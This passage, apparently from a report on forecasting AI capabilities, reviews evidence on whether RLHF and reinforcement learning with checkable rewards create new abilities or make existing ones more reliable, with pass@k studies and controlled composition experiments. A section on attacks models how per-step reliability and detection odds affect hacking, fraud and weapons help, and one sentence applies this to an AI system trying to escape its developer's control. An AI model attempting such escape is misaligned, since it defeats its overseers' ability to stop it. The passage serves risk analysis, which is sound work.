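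The comparison with post-trained models supports the original hypothesis less well. With the best program, the base version of SmolLM3, a model with 3 billion weights, scored 58.4 percent, while the post-trained version reached 82.8 percent. Even the lower score required a program of about 6.2 gigabytes, roughly the size of the model itself at two bytes per weight. A program that large could replace every weight in the model, so it makes little sense to say that it only brought out abilities the model already had. For the post-trained models, increasing the program size beyond about a kilobyte made almost no difference.

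Both post-trained models in this comparison had seen the GSM8K training problems, which may explain part of the 24-point gap. A better program might also still get a higher score from the base model. The experiment measures post-training as a whole, so it can't show how much RLHF contributed. It supports a weaker claim than LIMA's: pretraining makes a good score possible, and post-training makes that score much easier to get and sometimes raises it.

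Critics of the hypothesis, including Lambert, had pointed out that scores on many tasks keep rising with more fine-tuning. Vergara-Browne and colleagues answer that the hypothesis must be stated relative to a target score, since the last few points on a test may require far more information than the first seventy. The reply is fair, but it makes the hypothesis harder to refute because they decline to say how short a program or how high a score would count as superficial.

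*Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* (2025) used a stricter standard. It counted knowledge as superficial only if developers could recover it by retraining just the model's output layer, the last step before the token probabilities. The knowledge needed for reasoning tasks such as GSM8K did not meet this standard. Vergara-Browne and colleagues object that retraining only this layer is an inefficient way to adapt a model, and their short programs did much better on the same problems. Forecasters need to know what a base model can do with a little help, and for that purpose the objection seems right.

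### Whether RLHF sped up AI

A training method that does not change a model's abilities can still bring dangerous AI closer if it makes AI profitable and the profits pay for larger models. Paul Christiano, who had worked on RLHF at OpenAI, argued in *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research* that this effect had been small. He published the essay in January 2023, two months after the release of ChatGPT.

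Christiano argued partly that RLHF had close substitutes. In his view, training on good examples worked nearly as well, and developers had other ways to fix the most obvious faults. He also argued that commercial companies would have adopted RLHF before long even if safety researchers had never worked on it. RLHF did not seem to him to increase the kinds of capability most relevant to risk, except indirectly by making AI more useful. He added that holding RLHF back could backfire, because people would take longer to recognize what models could do, and progress would then come more abruptly once they did.

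One commenter found this baffling so soon after ChatGPT, which the commenter said differed from GPT-3 almost only in its use of RLHF. ChatGPT had set off a race between Google and Microsoft, and the commenter estimated that it had increased investment in AI by about $10 billion. Hardly any other company had built an RLHF system between the releases of the two models, which the commenter took as a sign that RLHF was less inevitable than Christiano supposed.

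Christiano replied that much else had changed. The underlying model had improved considerably between GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, on which ChatGPT ran. OpenAI had also trained ChatGPT for conversation and put it on a public website when few people had noticed how good language models had become. A fairer comparison was between two OpenAI models from 2022, text-davinci-002, which had only supervised training, and text-davinci-003, which had RLHF. Christiano judged the improvement between them real but modest. This comparison is also imperfect, since OpenAI may have changed other things between the two models.

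The published evidence is mixed on whether supervised training alone would have done nearly as well. Contractors preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 with SFT alone about 73 percent of the time, a substantial advantage for RLHF on the same base model. But LIMA, with supervised training on 1,000 carefully chosen examples, did better than DaVinci003. LIMA used a different base model, so the result does not isolate the effect of the training method, but it suggests that OpenAI could have gotten more out of supervised training with better demonstrations.

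A preference test may also miss a chatbot's worst behavior, which is what matters most to a company. Microsoft's Bing chatbot became notorious in February 2023 for hostile replies, and the commenter took this as a sign of what happens without RLHF. But the commenter was guessing about how Microsoft had trained it, and others blamed poor training data.

The two were closer on the size of the effect than they had first appeared. The commenter had meant $10 billion out of a total of perhaps $200 billion to $500 billion a year, and Christiano was willing to accept an increase of 2 to 5 percent. Christiano guessed that powerful AI would have arrived one to four weeks later without the release of ChatGPT, while the commenter guessed 8 to 16 weeks. Both are rough estimates for the whole product, of which RLHF was one part.

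Neither of them needed to claim that RLHF had taught ChatGPT much, because their dispute was about adoption, meaning how many people use a model and how much money follows. The InstructGPT preferences measure usefulness, or how easily an ordinary user gets a good result. The GPT-4 exams come closest to measuring underlying ability, which is what someone could get out of the model with good prompts and enough attempts. RLHF made these early models much more useful and probably helped adoption, but it changed their underlying ability little. A forecaster asking whether a particular model of that period could help to build a weapon could mostly ignore RLHF, apart from the refusals it had taught. A forecaster asking when a much stronger model would arrive had some reason to count RLHF, because it helped to attract investment.

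Usefulness and ability are harder to separate for long tasks. Suppose a task has 50 steps, and a single uncorrected mistake ruins it. A model that gets each step right 90 percent of the time will finish about one attempt in 200. If more training raises the per-step rate to 99 percent, the model will finish about three attempts in five, even though it could already do every step. The extra reliability may not matter to an attacker who can repeat the task freely, but it may determine whether an attack is possible at all if failed attempts alert the target.

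## Reinforcement learning on checkable tasks, tested by repeated sampling

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) rewards answers that pass a program's check. Models trained this way do far better at mathematics and programming than the base models they started from. Most published scores count one attempt per problem, so a base model that solves a problem once in a hundred attempts will usually fail it, even though it can reach the same answer as a trained model that succeeds every time. Since 2025, researchers have tried to distinguish new abilities from more reliable existing ones by letting both models attempt each problem hundreds or thousands of times.

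### How a checker trains a model

Most of these experiments use group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a reinforcement learning algorithm from DeepSeek. The model first writes a group of answers to one problem, for example eight. A program checks each answer and gives it a reward r of 1 if it passes and 0 if it fails. The algorithm then computes each answer's advantage, which compares its reward with those of the whole group:

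Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r)) / std(r)

If two of the eight answers pass, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each passing answer has an advantage of 1.73 and each failing answer has one of −0.58. The algorithm adjusts the weights to make the tokens of passing answers more likely and those of failing answers less likely. A limit on the size of each update keeps one unusual group from changing the model too much. The updated model then writes new answers, and the cycle repeats for hundreds or thousands of steps.

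Because the model learns only from its own answers, it learns nothing from a problem when all eight attempts fail. If each attempt has a 1 percent chance of success, about 8 percent of groups contain a success; if the chance is 0.01 percent, about one group in 1,250 does. The problems that most require new methods therefore supply the least signal, as *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) points out, and standard RLVR may need outside help, such as a sequence of problems that starts easy, before it can learn from them. Practice on solvable problems can also raise the chance of success on these problems until they begin to supply a signal, because all of a model's answers depend on the same weights.

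### Success within k attempts

If each attempt at a problem succeeds with probability p, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

Researchers average this over all the problems in a test. They don't know p, so they draw n answers to each problem, with n at least as large as k, and count the c correct ones. Their estimate for that problem is

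1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k answers from n. With 2 correct answers among 256, a random half of the answers contains at least one of the two about 75 percent of the time, so the estimate of pass@128 is 0.75.

The curves of two models can cross as the number of attempts, k, grows. Suppose a base model has a 1 percent chance of solving each problem in a test on each attempt, while a model trained with reinforcement learning (an RL model) always solves 70 percent of the problems and never solves the rest. The base model scores 1 percent with one attempt, 47 percent with 64 and 92 percent with 256. The RL model scores 70 percent with any number of attempts. The two scores are equal when 0.99ᵏ = 0.3, at a k of about 120, and the base model scores higher beyond that.

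### Base models that catch up

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) ran the best-known comparison of this kind in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, a runner-up for best paper at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. For mathematics, they compared Llama 3.1 8B and four Qwen2.5 models, the largest with 32 billion weights, with versions of the same models that had gone straight from pretraining to RLVR. The problems came from six tests, ranging from the school arithmetic of GSM8K to the 2024 AIME, an American competition for strong school students. Each model got 1,024 attempts per problem on the two smallest tests and mostly 128 on the others. They also tested two pairs of programming models and one pair that reads images.

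The RL models scored higher with one attempt, but the base models caught up after tens or hundreds of attempts and then moved ahead. On Minerva, a test of university-level science and mathematics, the 32-billion-parameter base model led by about 9 points at 128 attempts. On AIME, one RL model started nearly 30 points ahead but fell behind as the number of attempts increased.

The team also trained Qwen2.5-7B themselves and tested it on 821 competition problems that they had kept out of the training data:

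| GRPO training steps | Solved in one attempt | Solved within 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (base model) | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% |

Longer training made the model more accurate on a single attempt but reduced the number of problems it could solve at all. On the easier MATH500 test, however, the model was still a point ahead of the base model at 256 attempts after 150 training steps, and it fell behind only with further training. Five other reinforcement learning algorithms gave similar results. All six left one-attempt accuracy more than 40 points below the base model's score with 256 attempts. A forecaster therefore can't treat a base model's score over many attempts as the one-attempt score it will have after RLVR.

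Yue and colleagues then checked which problems each model had solved. On AIME, one base model solved 23 of the 30 problems. Its RL version solved 19, all of which the base model had also solved. In a sample from a programming test, the RL model solved 20 problems, and the starting model had solved all but one of them. The base model also gave the RL model's answers a high probability, though the team measured this on only two problems.

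By contrast, distillation, which is SFT on a stronger model's answers, raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B well above its base model at every number of attempts. The training solutions, written by DeepSeek's R1, contained methods that the smaller model would otherwise have had to find by chance.

### Problems that the base model never solved

The main counter-evidence comes from ProRL (prolonged reinforcement learning). Researchers at NVIDIA and elsewhere started with a Qwen model with 1.5 billion weights that had already learned from R1's solutions. They trained it for much longer than usual on more varied tasks, with several measures to keep its answers diverse. They argue that base models catch up only in fields they already know well, and that reinforcement learning can greatly extend what a model solves in other fields.

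*The Invisible Leash?* (Wu, Xuan and colleagues, 2025), which some of ProRL's developers co-wrote, tested the ProRL models with up to 16,384 attempts per problem. The second version of ProRL solved 48 problems that the base model never solved, 39 of them outside mathematics. The first version stayed ahead of the base model at every number of attempts on one-dimensional pattern puzzles, a box-moving planning task and colouring graphs with 20 points. On these tasks, ProRL seems to have made new problems solvable in practice.

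But the second version also failed on 175 problems that the base model had solved. On puzzles about counting animals' legs, the first version solved 28 percent with one attempt, compared with 4 percent for the base model, but with 1,024 attempts it solved 30 percent and the base model 40 percent. Large gains could also come entirely from solving the same problems more reliably. On one graph-colouring test, ProRL solved 96 percent of problems at the first attempt and the base model 12 percent, yet both solved all of them within 2,048 attempts.

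A model that "never" solves a task in 1,024 attempts probably has less than a 0.3 percent chance of success per attempt, but that chance may not be zero.

### Better sampling without training

If RLVR mostly makes a model's better answers more probable, a different way of sampling from the base model might do the same. Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, tried this without any training or answer checker. Their method draws whole answers y from a sharpened version of the base model's distribution:

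p_α(y | x) ∝ p₀(y | x)^α

With α = 4, an answer that was twice as probable as another becomes 16 times as probable. The formula is the same as for ideal RLHF, with (α − 1) log p₀(y | x) in place of R/β, so the model's own confidence serves as the reward.

Programs commonly sharpen each next-token choice separately, by sampling at a low temperature, but this gives a different result from sharpening whole answers. Suppose a model has three possible answers. One begins with A and has probability 0.4, and two begin with B and have probability 0.3 each. B is the more probable first token, so sharpening token by token with α = 4 selects B 84 percent of the time. Sharpening whole answers with the same α selects the most probable answer, which begins with A, 61 percent of the time.

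No program can compute this distribution over all possible texts, so Karan and Du approximate it by revision. The program cuts a draft at a random point, has the model rewrite the rest, and uses the probabilities of the two versions to decide which to keep. This takes about nine times as many tokens as ordinary sampling. They compared it with GRPO on mathematics problems, using Qwen2.5-Math-7B:

| Method | MATH500 | HumanEval (code) | GPQA (science) |
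|---|---|---|---|
| Base model, ordinary sampling | 49.6% | 32.9% | 27.8% |
| Low temperature | 69.0% | 51.2% | 35.3% |
| Sharpened whole answers | 74.8% | 57.3% | 38.9% |
| GRPO | 78.5% | 53.7% | 39.9% |

The method comes close to GRPO in mathematics and beats it in programming, which this GRPO run did not train the model on. Sampling the base model at low temperature is enough to produce two thirds of GRPO's gain on MATH500, so part of the apparent effect of training comes from comparing the trained model with a base model sampled unusually randomly.

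In one careful retest, the result did not extend to harder problems. In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) applied the method to Qwen3-4B-Base. It added 2 points on MATH500, while reinforcement learning added 13. On AIME 2024 it scored 9.6 percent, no better than ordinary sampling at 10 percent, while the RL model scored 23.1 percent. More of the answers ended without a result, so a limit above 8,192 tokens might have helped.

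Zhang and colleagues then ran the base and RL models side by side. Wherever the models' most probable next tokens differed, they used the RL model's choice, and otherwise they let the base model write. The RL model supplied only about 4 percent of the tokens, but this recovered 90.5 percent of its gain on 120 AIME problems. Forcing the base model to begin with "Alright", the RL model's usual first word, recovered 35 percent. So the base model could write nearly all of a good solution, but it needed the RL model's choices at a few points, and someone with only the base model would not know which choices to change.

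### Why the results differ

The choice of tasks probably explains much of the disagreement. Pretraining data includes a great deal of mathematics, so a base model may already have some way of solving most competition problems. It has more to learn on less familiar tasks. *AuXSpec* (2026) describes a 27-billion-parameter model that writes formal specifications, which state what a program must do in a form that a computer can test. Given 256 attempts per problem, the RL model solved 96 percent of the problems, compared with 86 percent for the SFT model it started from. The RL model solved 33 problems that the SFT model did not, and failed on one that the SFT model solved.

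*Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (2026) found that the curves crossed in the opposite direction on one category of tasks that required tools. The RL model was slightly behind the base model with one attempt and 4 points ahead with 64. *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (2026) reported a controlled experiment in which the base model solved none of the hardest problems in 1,024 attempts, but could solve them within 16 after reinforcement learning. Factual recall looks more like mathematics. *Beyond Reasoning* (2026) found that RL models' lead on trivia questions narrowed as the number of attempts approached 256, which suggests that training had made facts the model already stored easier to retrieve.

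The evidence that longer training makes the difference is weaker. Yue and colleagues' model solved fewer problems at large k as training went on. In *What Outcome RL Buys*, Shan Yang (2026) used physics and mathematics problems to compare twenty released RL models with the reasoning models they started from. Yang divided each gain into three parts, which were finishing before the token limit, being right more often after finishing, and solving problems that the starting model got wrong in all eight attempts. The last part never exceeded 2.1 percentage points and had almost no correlation with the number of training steps. But these starting models had already learned long reasoning from stronger models, so they may have had less left to discover than an ordinary base model.

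Lucky guesses can also inflate a base model's score at large k. Every AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses would include the right one 64 percent of the time. Yue and colleagues therefore removed the AIME problems that seemed easy to guess and read the solutions to the hardest that remained. The base model had produced valid reasoning for five of the six they could judge. Reading by hand can miss errors, though. One of the two base-model solutions they print as examples of correct reasoning gets the right answer, 73, through two addition errors of 100 that cancel out. Still, guessing can't be the whole explanation, because the curves also cross on programming tests, which a guess almost never passes.

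Some published crossings may not be real. *When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real* (Chen Yang, 2026) re-tested nine public RL models, including four from Yue and colleagues' experiments. The curves for those four crossed at between 25 and 74 attempts, but in three cases the RL model's later deficit was small enough to be chance. The results also depended on the limit on answer length. An RL model called DeepScaleR stayed ahead of its base model with 8,000 tokens per answer, but fell behind on the same 1,000 problems with 32,000. At the lower limit, 31 percent of the base model's answers were cut off.

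Chen Yang then used the longer limit on 1,060 new competition problems. Two models with 1.5 billion weights fell behind their base model. One of them, ProRL's, led by 11 points with one attempt but trailed by 2 with 128 attempts. Two models with 7 billion weights showed no clear loss.

A few problems caused all of the loss. ProRL's model never solved 33 problems that its base model had solved at least once, and it often repeated the same wrong answer when it attempted one of them. It improved on other hard problems. Reinforcement learning had not simply sharpened the base model evenly. The base model solved each of two AIME problems in 14 of 128 attempts, but after ProRL's training, the model solved one of them 105 times and the other never.

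In a separate experiment, Yang trained one small base model in several ways and gave each version up to 4,096 attempts at 3,000 problems. Four GRPO versions fell behind the base model at around 200 attempts and ended up solving 10 to 17 fewer problems. A version trained on worked solutions stayed ahead of the base model throughout and ended up solving 24 more. Wu and colleagues found a similar contrast on Minerva, where a variant of GRPO scored higher than SFT with one attempt (41 percent versus 36 percent) but lower with 256 (55 percent versus 67 percent).

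In open models with up to about 30 billion weights, RLVR mostly makes existing abilities more reliable. It also adds some new ones, chiefly on tasks that pretraining seems to cover thinly. None of these experiments includes the much larger reinforcement learning runs at the leading companies, which could add more new abilities.

### Reliability on long tasks

Even if RLVR added no new abilities, a forecaster could not ignore it. In the earlier example of a 50-step task, raising the success rate per step from 90 to 99 percent lifts the chance of finishing from about 0.5 percent (0.9⁵⁰) to about 60 percent (0.99⁵⁰). The average number of attempts needed falls from 194 to fewer than two. If each attempt takes an hour of computing, the average computing time falls from more than a week to less than two hours.

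With 200 steps, the less reliable model succeeds about once in 1.4 billion attempts and the more reliable one 13 percent of the time. A researcher who tested the base model on the whole task would see no success at any realistic k and conclude that reinforcement learning had created the ability. A researcher who tested each step separately would conclude that it had only made the steps more reliable. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues along these lines that RLVR does create abilities, because improving steps a model can already do produces long solutions that were absent from the base model. The result on the whole task is what matters for forecasting what models can accomplish, although how much further training will improve reliability depends on how reinforcement learning scales.

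The calculation assumes that errors are independent and permanent, the same assumption that weakened LeCun's argument about accumulating errors. A model that corrects its mistakes will do better than the formula predicts. If a model always fails at the same step, repeated attempts will not help it finish.

Checking each step also reduces the advantage of reinforcement learning. If the base model can test its work after every step and retry once, its success rate per step rises from 90 percent to 1 − 0.1², or 99 percent. It then matches the RL model with about 10 percent more work. Reinforcement learning therefore matters most on long tasks where mistakes are hard to detect until the end.

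### When one success is enough

A high pass@k is useful to an attacker only if the attacker can tell which attempt succeeded and can tolerate the failures. Searching for security flaws in a copy of a program nearly meets both conditions, because the attacker can test each candidate on a private computer, where nobody sees the failures and a working attack is easy to recognise. A base model with a 1 percent chance of success per attempt could already be dangerous here, and reinforcement learning would mainly reduce the number of attempts needed. Some AI research is similar, such as making code run faster or tuning a small model against a fixed test, but few developers could afford to repeat a full-size training run a hundred times.

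A novice who wants to make a biological weapon, by contrast, can't easily find the one right laboratory procedure among 256, because each test takes materials, time and skill. The reliability of the first answer therefore matters far more to this user than pass@256. An expert might recognise the right procedure and so get more out of an unreliable model, but also needs less help.

An attack on a live computer network falls in between, because the attacker can keep trying until somebody notices. If each failed attempt alerts the defenders with probability d, and the attacker continues until success or discovery, the chance of success is

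p / (p + (1 − p)d)

Suppose that an attack has 50 steps and that half of all failures raise the alarm. A model that gets each step right 90 percent of the time would succeed in about 1 percent of attacks, and one that gets each step right 99 percent of the time would succeed in about 75 percent. The same calculation applies to an AI system trying to escape its developer's control, if the developer would shut it down after catching one attempt.

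How reliable a model must be to help with fraud depends on the fraud. A swindler who writes to a million people can tolerate a very low success rate, but someone who impersonates a minister to a particular official may get only one conversation. Many attacks also have a part that the attacker can rehearse and a part that has to work the first time. For the first part, a forecaster should look at what the base model can do in many attempts. The second part depends on how often the model succeeds in a single attempt, and RLVR has its largest and best-documented effect on that rate.

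## When later training adds an ability

When a base model fails every attempt at a problem, sampling alone can't show whether it lacked a method or just used one very rarely. The pretraining data could help, because later training is unlikely to have discovered a method that already appears there in thousands of worked solutions. But for most models, nobody outside the company can search that data.

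Some researchers have therefore designed tasks for which they control what a model learns before reinforcement learning begins. They know whether the earlier training data included the method the model ends up using. They can also check every step of its answers, and repeat the experiment with different pretraining to see what reinforcement learning depended on. They still need to sample the model's answers, because a network can combine what it has seen in new ways. But because they know the data, they can tell whether the model copied a habit from it or put together a method during training.

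### Two functions and their composition

Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, wrote 25 short functions that change a string of letters. One removes the vowels, so that "cat" becomes "ct", and another adds a reversed copy, so that "ct" becomes "cttc". The functions had meaningless names such as func_16, so a model could not tell from the names what they did.

The team first taught the functions one at a time to the instruction-following version of Llama 3.1 8B. They gave it a function's code and a string, asked for the output, and kept the correct solutions. Then they deleted the code from the prompts and fine-tuned the model on the resulting examples, about 116,000 in all. This is rejection fine-tuning (RFT), which is SFT on a model's own answers that have passed a check. Afterwards the model had to apply a function such as func_16 given only its name.

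In the second stage, the model practised on pairs such as func_2(func_16(x)), and a program rewarded it only for a correct final string. Training used pairs from one set of functions and the tests used the others, so the model could not pass by remembering a pair. For comparison, the team gave other copies of the model more practice on single functions, or RFT on the same pairs:

| Second stage | Two functions | Three functions |
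|---|---|---|
| RL on single functions | under 25% | near 0% |
| RFT on pairs | 15% | at most 2.6% |
| RL on pairs | 64% | 27% |

Accuracy on four-function problems also rose, from 1 to about 15 percent, although training had never gone beyond two functions. Before RL on pairs, more than half of the answers to three-function problems ignored the nesting altogether. Afterwards none did, and most remaining failures came from getting a single function wrong.

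Chaining carried over to Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. A model that had learned the basic Countdown steps solved about 17 percent of three-number puzzles. Reinforcement learning (RL) on string problems that included pairs raised this to 35 percent, without any RL on Countdown. A model that had the same string training but had not been taught the basic Countdown steps failed completely.

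Yuan and colleagues also repeated the sampling test. On five-function problems, the RL model's lead over the base model grew from 4 points with one attempt to about 25 points with 1,024. In most of the mathematics tests by Yue and colleagues, the lead had shrunk and then reversed as attempts increased. Yuan and colleagues take the growing lead as clear evidence of a new skill, but it shows only that the base model's successes are rare compared with the number of attempts, not that they are absent. For example, if training raised the chance of success per attempt from 0.01 to 0.1 percent, the lead would grow from about a tenth of a point with one attempt to 54 points with 1,024, then vanish by 100,000.

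The starting model had already solved about 5 percent of the three-function problems. Llama's pretraining data is unknown, but it very likely includes a great deal of code with nested function calls. Reinforcement learning may have taught the model to treat func_2(func_16(x)) the way it already treated ordinary code. That would still be useful, and RFT on the same pairs did not teach it, but it is hard to say how much of the ability was new.

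### A toy language with every step on record

Azwar Abdulsalam, Nishil Patel and Andrew Saxe avoided this difficulty in *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* by pretraining a small network from scratch on an artificial language of 20 letters. Each letter can expand into any of one to three longer strings, and no two letters share a string, so every expansion can be reversed. If b expands to dff, then dff contracts to b. The network learned from random chains of these steps, each applying a single rule.

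The network then had to contract long words to a single letter each, using at most 256 tokens per word. For the harder problems, even the shortest solution that applies one rule at a time exceeds this limit, so the network has to take shortcuts. For example, if ae contracts to c and bc contracts to a, it can go from bae to a in one step. Pretraining had included no such steps. The reward depended only on the format and the last letter, so an invalid shortcut could also receive it. The researchers therefore checked every step against the rules.

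The pretrained network solved 10 of the 16 easiest problems within 1,024 attempts, but none of the 32 problems in the two hardest groups. The RL model eventually solved those 32 within 16 attempts. Its recorded steps show that it first became better at applying single rules. Valid shortcuts began to spread after about 5,000 rounds of training and outnumbered single-rule steps by about round 12,500. By the end, most of the valid shortcuts were ones the model had used before.

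RFT improved faster at first and then stalled. It tried plenty of shortcuts, but most were invalid. Abdulsalam and colleagues trace the difference to failed answers, which RFT throws away and GRPO uses. Take some feature of an answer, such as one particular shortcut. In a group of G answers of which n succeed, suppose that k⁺ of the successes and k⁻ of the failures contain it. GRPO then pushes the feature up or down in proportion to

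√(n(G − n)) × (k⁺/n − k⁻/(G − n))

Suppose two of four answers succeed, and an invalid shortcut appears in one of the two successes and both failures. The expression is 2 × (0.5 − 1) = −1, so GRPO makes the shortcut less likely. RFT would train the model to copy the shortcut from the successful answer.

The team also varied the pretraining data. Networks pretrained on data that rarely had several contractions in a row developed few valid shortcuts, even when the overall share of contractions was as high as for a network that did develop them. So reinforcement learning built methods that were not in the data, but only from sequences familiar from pretraining.

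The result held in Qwen3-4B, a pretrained language model about a hundred times larger, which had to simplify logic circuits in at most 128 tokens. Fine-tuning had taught it to remove one gate at a time, and it solved 39 of 40 circuits where this method fit within the limit. On four harder sets of 40 circuits, it rarely succeeded even in 1,024 attempts. After GRPO, it solved 27, 20, 6 and 4 circuits in the respective sets within 16 attempts. It also correctly applied a shortcut that training had never required, in 7 of 9 circuits. However, it never used a different form of shortcut in the 11 circuits where that would have helped.

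A model that solves 39 of 40 short circuits by removing gates one at a time could probably solve many of the longer ones with a higher token limit. Reinforcement learning added a way to solve them in fewer tokens. Whether that counts as a new ability depends on whether the comparison holds the token limit fixed.

### Elicitation and creation within a budget

Li and Liu build that dependence into their definitions. They define a model's accessible support as the set of behaviours it can produce in practice, given limits on sampling, search, and how far training may move it from the base model. They call training elicitation if it makes behaviours within this set more likely, and capability creation if it enlarges the set.

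They offer this as a diagnostic idea and give no formula. In a simple version, a task would count as accessible if k attempts had at least an even chance of including a success, which requires a success rate of at least about 0.69/k per attempt. With 1,000 attempts, the threshold is about one success in 1,400 attempts.

Li and Liu distinguish four situations. In "demonstration-covered elicitation", the model already often behaves as wanted and the training examples cover that behaviour well, as with following a format. In "tail reweighting", the complete answer is rare but turns up under heavy sampling. Training can then cause a large jump in scores that looks like a new ability. In "barrier-crossing discovery", ordinary sampling almost never gets through a series of unlikely intermediate steps, so the model needs help, such as search, rewards for partial progress or a tool. The "unsupported"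 case is the limiting case, where the model gives the behaviour zero probability and training has to bring in new information.

The name of the algorithm doesn't determine which of these has happened. SFT can bring in new methods when a stronger model writes the solutions, as in distillation, while SFT on a model's own correct answers mostly makes those answers more frequent. Reinforcement learning with a heavy penalty for leaving the base model also mostly changes how often the model gives answers it could already produce. When reinforcement learning beats SFT on a few human examples, the reason may be the checker, which picks out rare successes that the human examples lacked. Li and Liu therefore want researchers to compare reinforcement learning with SFT on answers selected by the same checker. The RFT runs above come close to that comparison, and reinforcement learning still did much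 better.

The account has a gap because it relies on the formula for ideal KL-regularised training, which treats each prompt separately. Under that formula, the model keeps its old answers to any prompt that never appears in training. In a real network, rewards on two-function problems can also change the answers to three-function problems, as they did for Llama. Training on easier versions of a task can therefore also get a model past a barrier, even if the reward checks only the final answer.

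### When there is nothing to reward

Other experiments found no such effect. In *Select and Improve*, Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026) taught a model with 1.5 billion weights to do arithmetic with unfamiliar symbols. Some copies learned only to work forwards from the start of a problem, and others learned to work backwards as well. Reinforcement learning on longer problems raised the two-method model's score from 47 to 96 percent, mostly by teaching it which method suited which problem. The forwards-only model's score rose only from 57 to 58 percent, and no new method appeared.

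They then chained problems together so that each required the answer to the one before. If fine-tuning had included two-part chains, reinforcement learning extended the skill to chains of three to five parts. If it hadn't, reinforcement learning failed, even though the model could do each part separately. Krishnamurthy and colleagues note the tension with the string-function result. Ma and Anand (2026), in *Irreducible Supervision Enables Compositional Generalization in Post-Training*, report the same failure for programs that transform coloured grids. A model that had seen only single-step programs produced no two-step programs when trained with GRPO.

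The difficulty of the first problems used in reinforcement learning may explain much of this. Llama started on two-function problems, and it must have been able to solve some of them because it already solved some three-function problems. The arithmetic model started on chains of three or more, so it would have earned no reward if it never completed one.

Qu (2026), in *Primitives and Paths*, turns this idea into two measurements to take before reinforcement learning begins. Full-solution support is the chance that the model produces a complete correct solution within a feasible number of attempts K, which is pass@K. Primitive coverage asks whether it can carry out each step when someone hands it the right starting point and names the operation. The score is that of the weakest step:

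c(x) = minⱼ qⱼ

where qⱼ is the success rate on step j of task x.

When coverage and support are both high, Qu expects amplification, in which reinforcement learning makes the model produce its existing solutions more often. When coverage is high and support is low, the task is composition-limited, meaning the model can do the parts but does not combine them. When both are low, the task is acquisition-limited, and the model needs further teaching before reinforcement learning can help much. High support with low coverage suggests a faulty measurement, because a model that solves the whole task must have some way of doing the parts.

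The researcher collects correct reference solutions from people, stronger models or programs and divides them into steps. The researcher sets the cut-offs for "high" and "low" before measuring both quantities, and reads a sample of the successes to exclude lucky guesses. In a further test, the researcher gives the model the first t steps of a solution and measures H(t), how often the model finishes it. If H(t) is much larger than H(0), the model has trouble assembling the solution rather than carrying it out.

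Qu tried this on three models with between 1 and 1.7 billion weights. Operation F moves the first digit of a five-digit string to the end, and operation G adds three to the first digit, with 9 followed by 0. Each problem mixed two to four operations. The models differed in what fine-tuning had taught them, and all then went through the same 150 GRPO updates. The table gives the share of problems solved in one attempt, before and after:

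| Taught before RL | Qwen3-1.7B | Gemma-3-1B | Qwen2.5-1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| F only | 0 → 0% | 0 → 0% | 0 → 0% |
| F and G separately | 0 → 0% | 0 → 48% | 0 → 0% |
| F and G, plus 100 mixed examples | 6 → 45% | 55 → 98% | 5 → 31% |
| F, plus 300 mixed examples | 0.3 → 17% | 0.1 → 23% | 0.5 → 40% |

In the second row, all three models performed F and G almost perfectly when given them separately, but never solved a mixed problem in testing. Two of them learned nothing from reinforcement learning because they never produced a complete solution to reward. A hundred mixed examples were enough for those two to start learning from it.

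Gemma's improvement looked like an exception until Qu checked the training problems. Before reinforcement learning, Gemma had solved 6 of the 2,000 problems at least once in 64 attempts. That could be as few as six successes in 128,000 attempts. At that rate, the 9,600 test attempts would more likely than not include no successes. Gemma failed all 9,600 but solved nearly half of the problems on the first try after reinforcement learning, so a forecaster who relied on the test would have had no warning.

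Primitive coverage was a weaker predictor. The models in the last row still failed to perform G alone, yet they used it correctly inside longer solutions and improved substantially. Qu concedes that the experiments don't show that coverage predicts anything that support doesn't. Coverage may matter earlier in the process. The 100 mixed examples that helped models that knew both operations didn't help models that knew only F, so knowing each operation seems to make it easier to teach a model to combine them.

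A model may fail at a combination because it does not chain the steps at all, or because it chains them but makes too many mistakes. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* studies the second kind of failure. Models trained only on single operations in invented algebras had success rates on problems of two to five operations that closely followed the product of their success rates on the steps. Improving the individual steps is enough if a model already knows how to chain them, but not otherwise, as He, Li and colleagues (2026) found in *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*. In their experiments with lists and search trees, RL on single insertions and deletions barely improved sequences that mixed the two, while RL on the sequences improved both the sequences and the single operations.

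The same division may explain two conflicting results. *OMEGA* (2025) reported that models trained by RL on separate mathematical skills mostly could not combine them. In *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025), a model trained to simulate one kind of motion at a time went on to solve 60 to 70 percent of problems with unseen combinations, up from almost none. It wrote its solutions as programs, and a model trained on a lot of code may already be able to combine two features in one program. Its success rate stayed near zero on problems that required a qualitatively different kind of motion.

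### Costing a dinner

Suppose a model has to calculate what the missing ingredients for a meal will cost, and a program checks its total. The model receives a recipe for four people, the number of guests, a list of what is in the cupboard and a shop's price list. It must scale the amounts, convert cups to grams, subtract what is already there, round up to whole packets and add the prices.

The model succeeds 98, 95, 97, 92 and 96 percent of the time when asked to do the five steps separately, so its primitive coverage, the lowest of these rates, is 0.92. If it carried out the steps in order at these rates, it would get the total right about 80 percent of the time, but it fails all 1,024 attempts, usually because it prices the ingredients before checking the cupboard. Errors within the steps can't explain a gap that large. When someone supplies the scaled and converted amounts, the model finishes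 correctly 40 percent of the time, which also suggests that its difficulty is in putting the steps together.

The two schemes would classify this model, and three others with different records, as follows:

| Record of the starting model | Li and Liu | Qu | Training likely to help |
|---|---|---|---|
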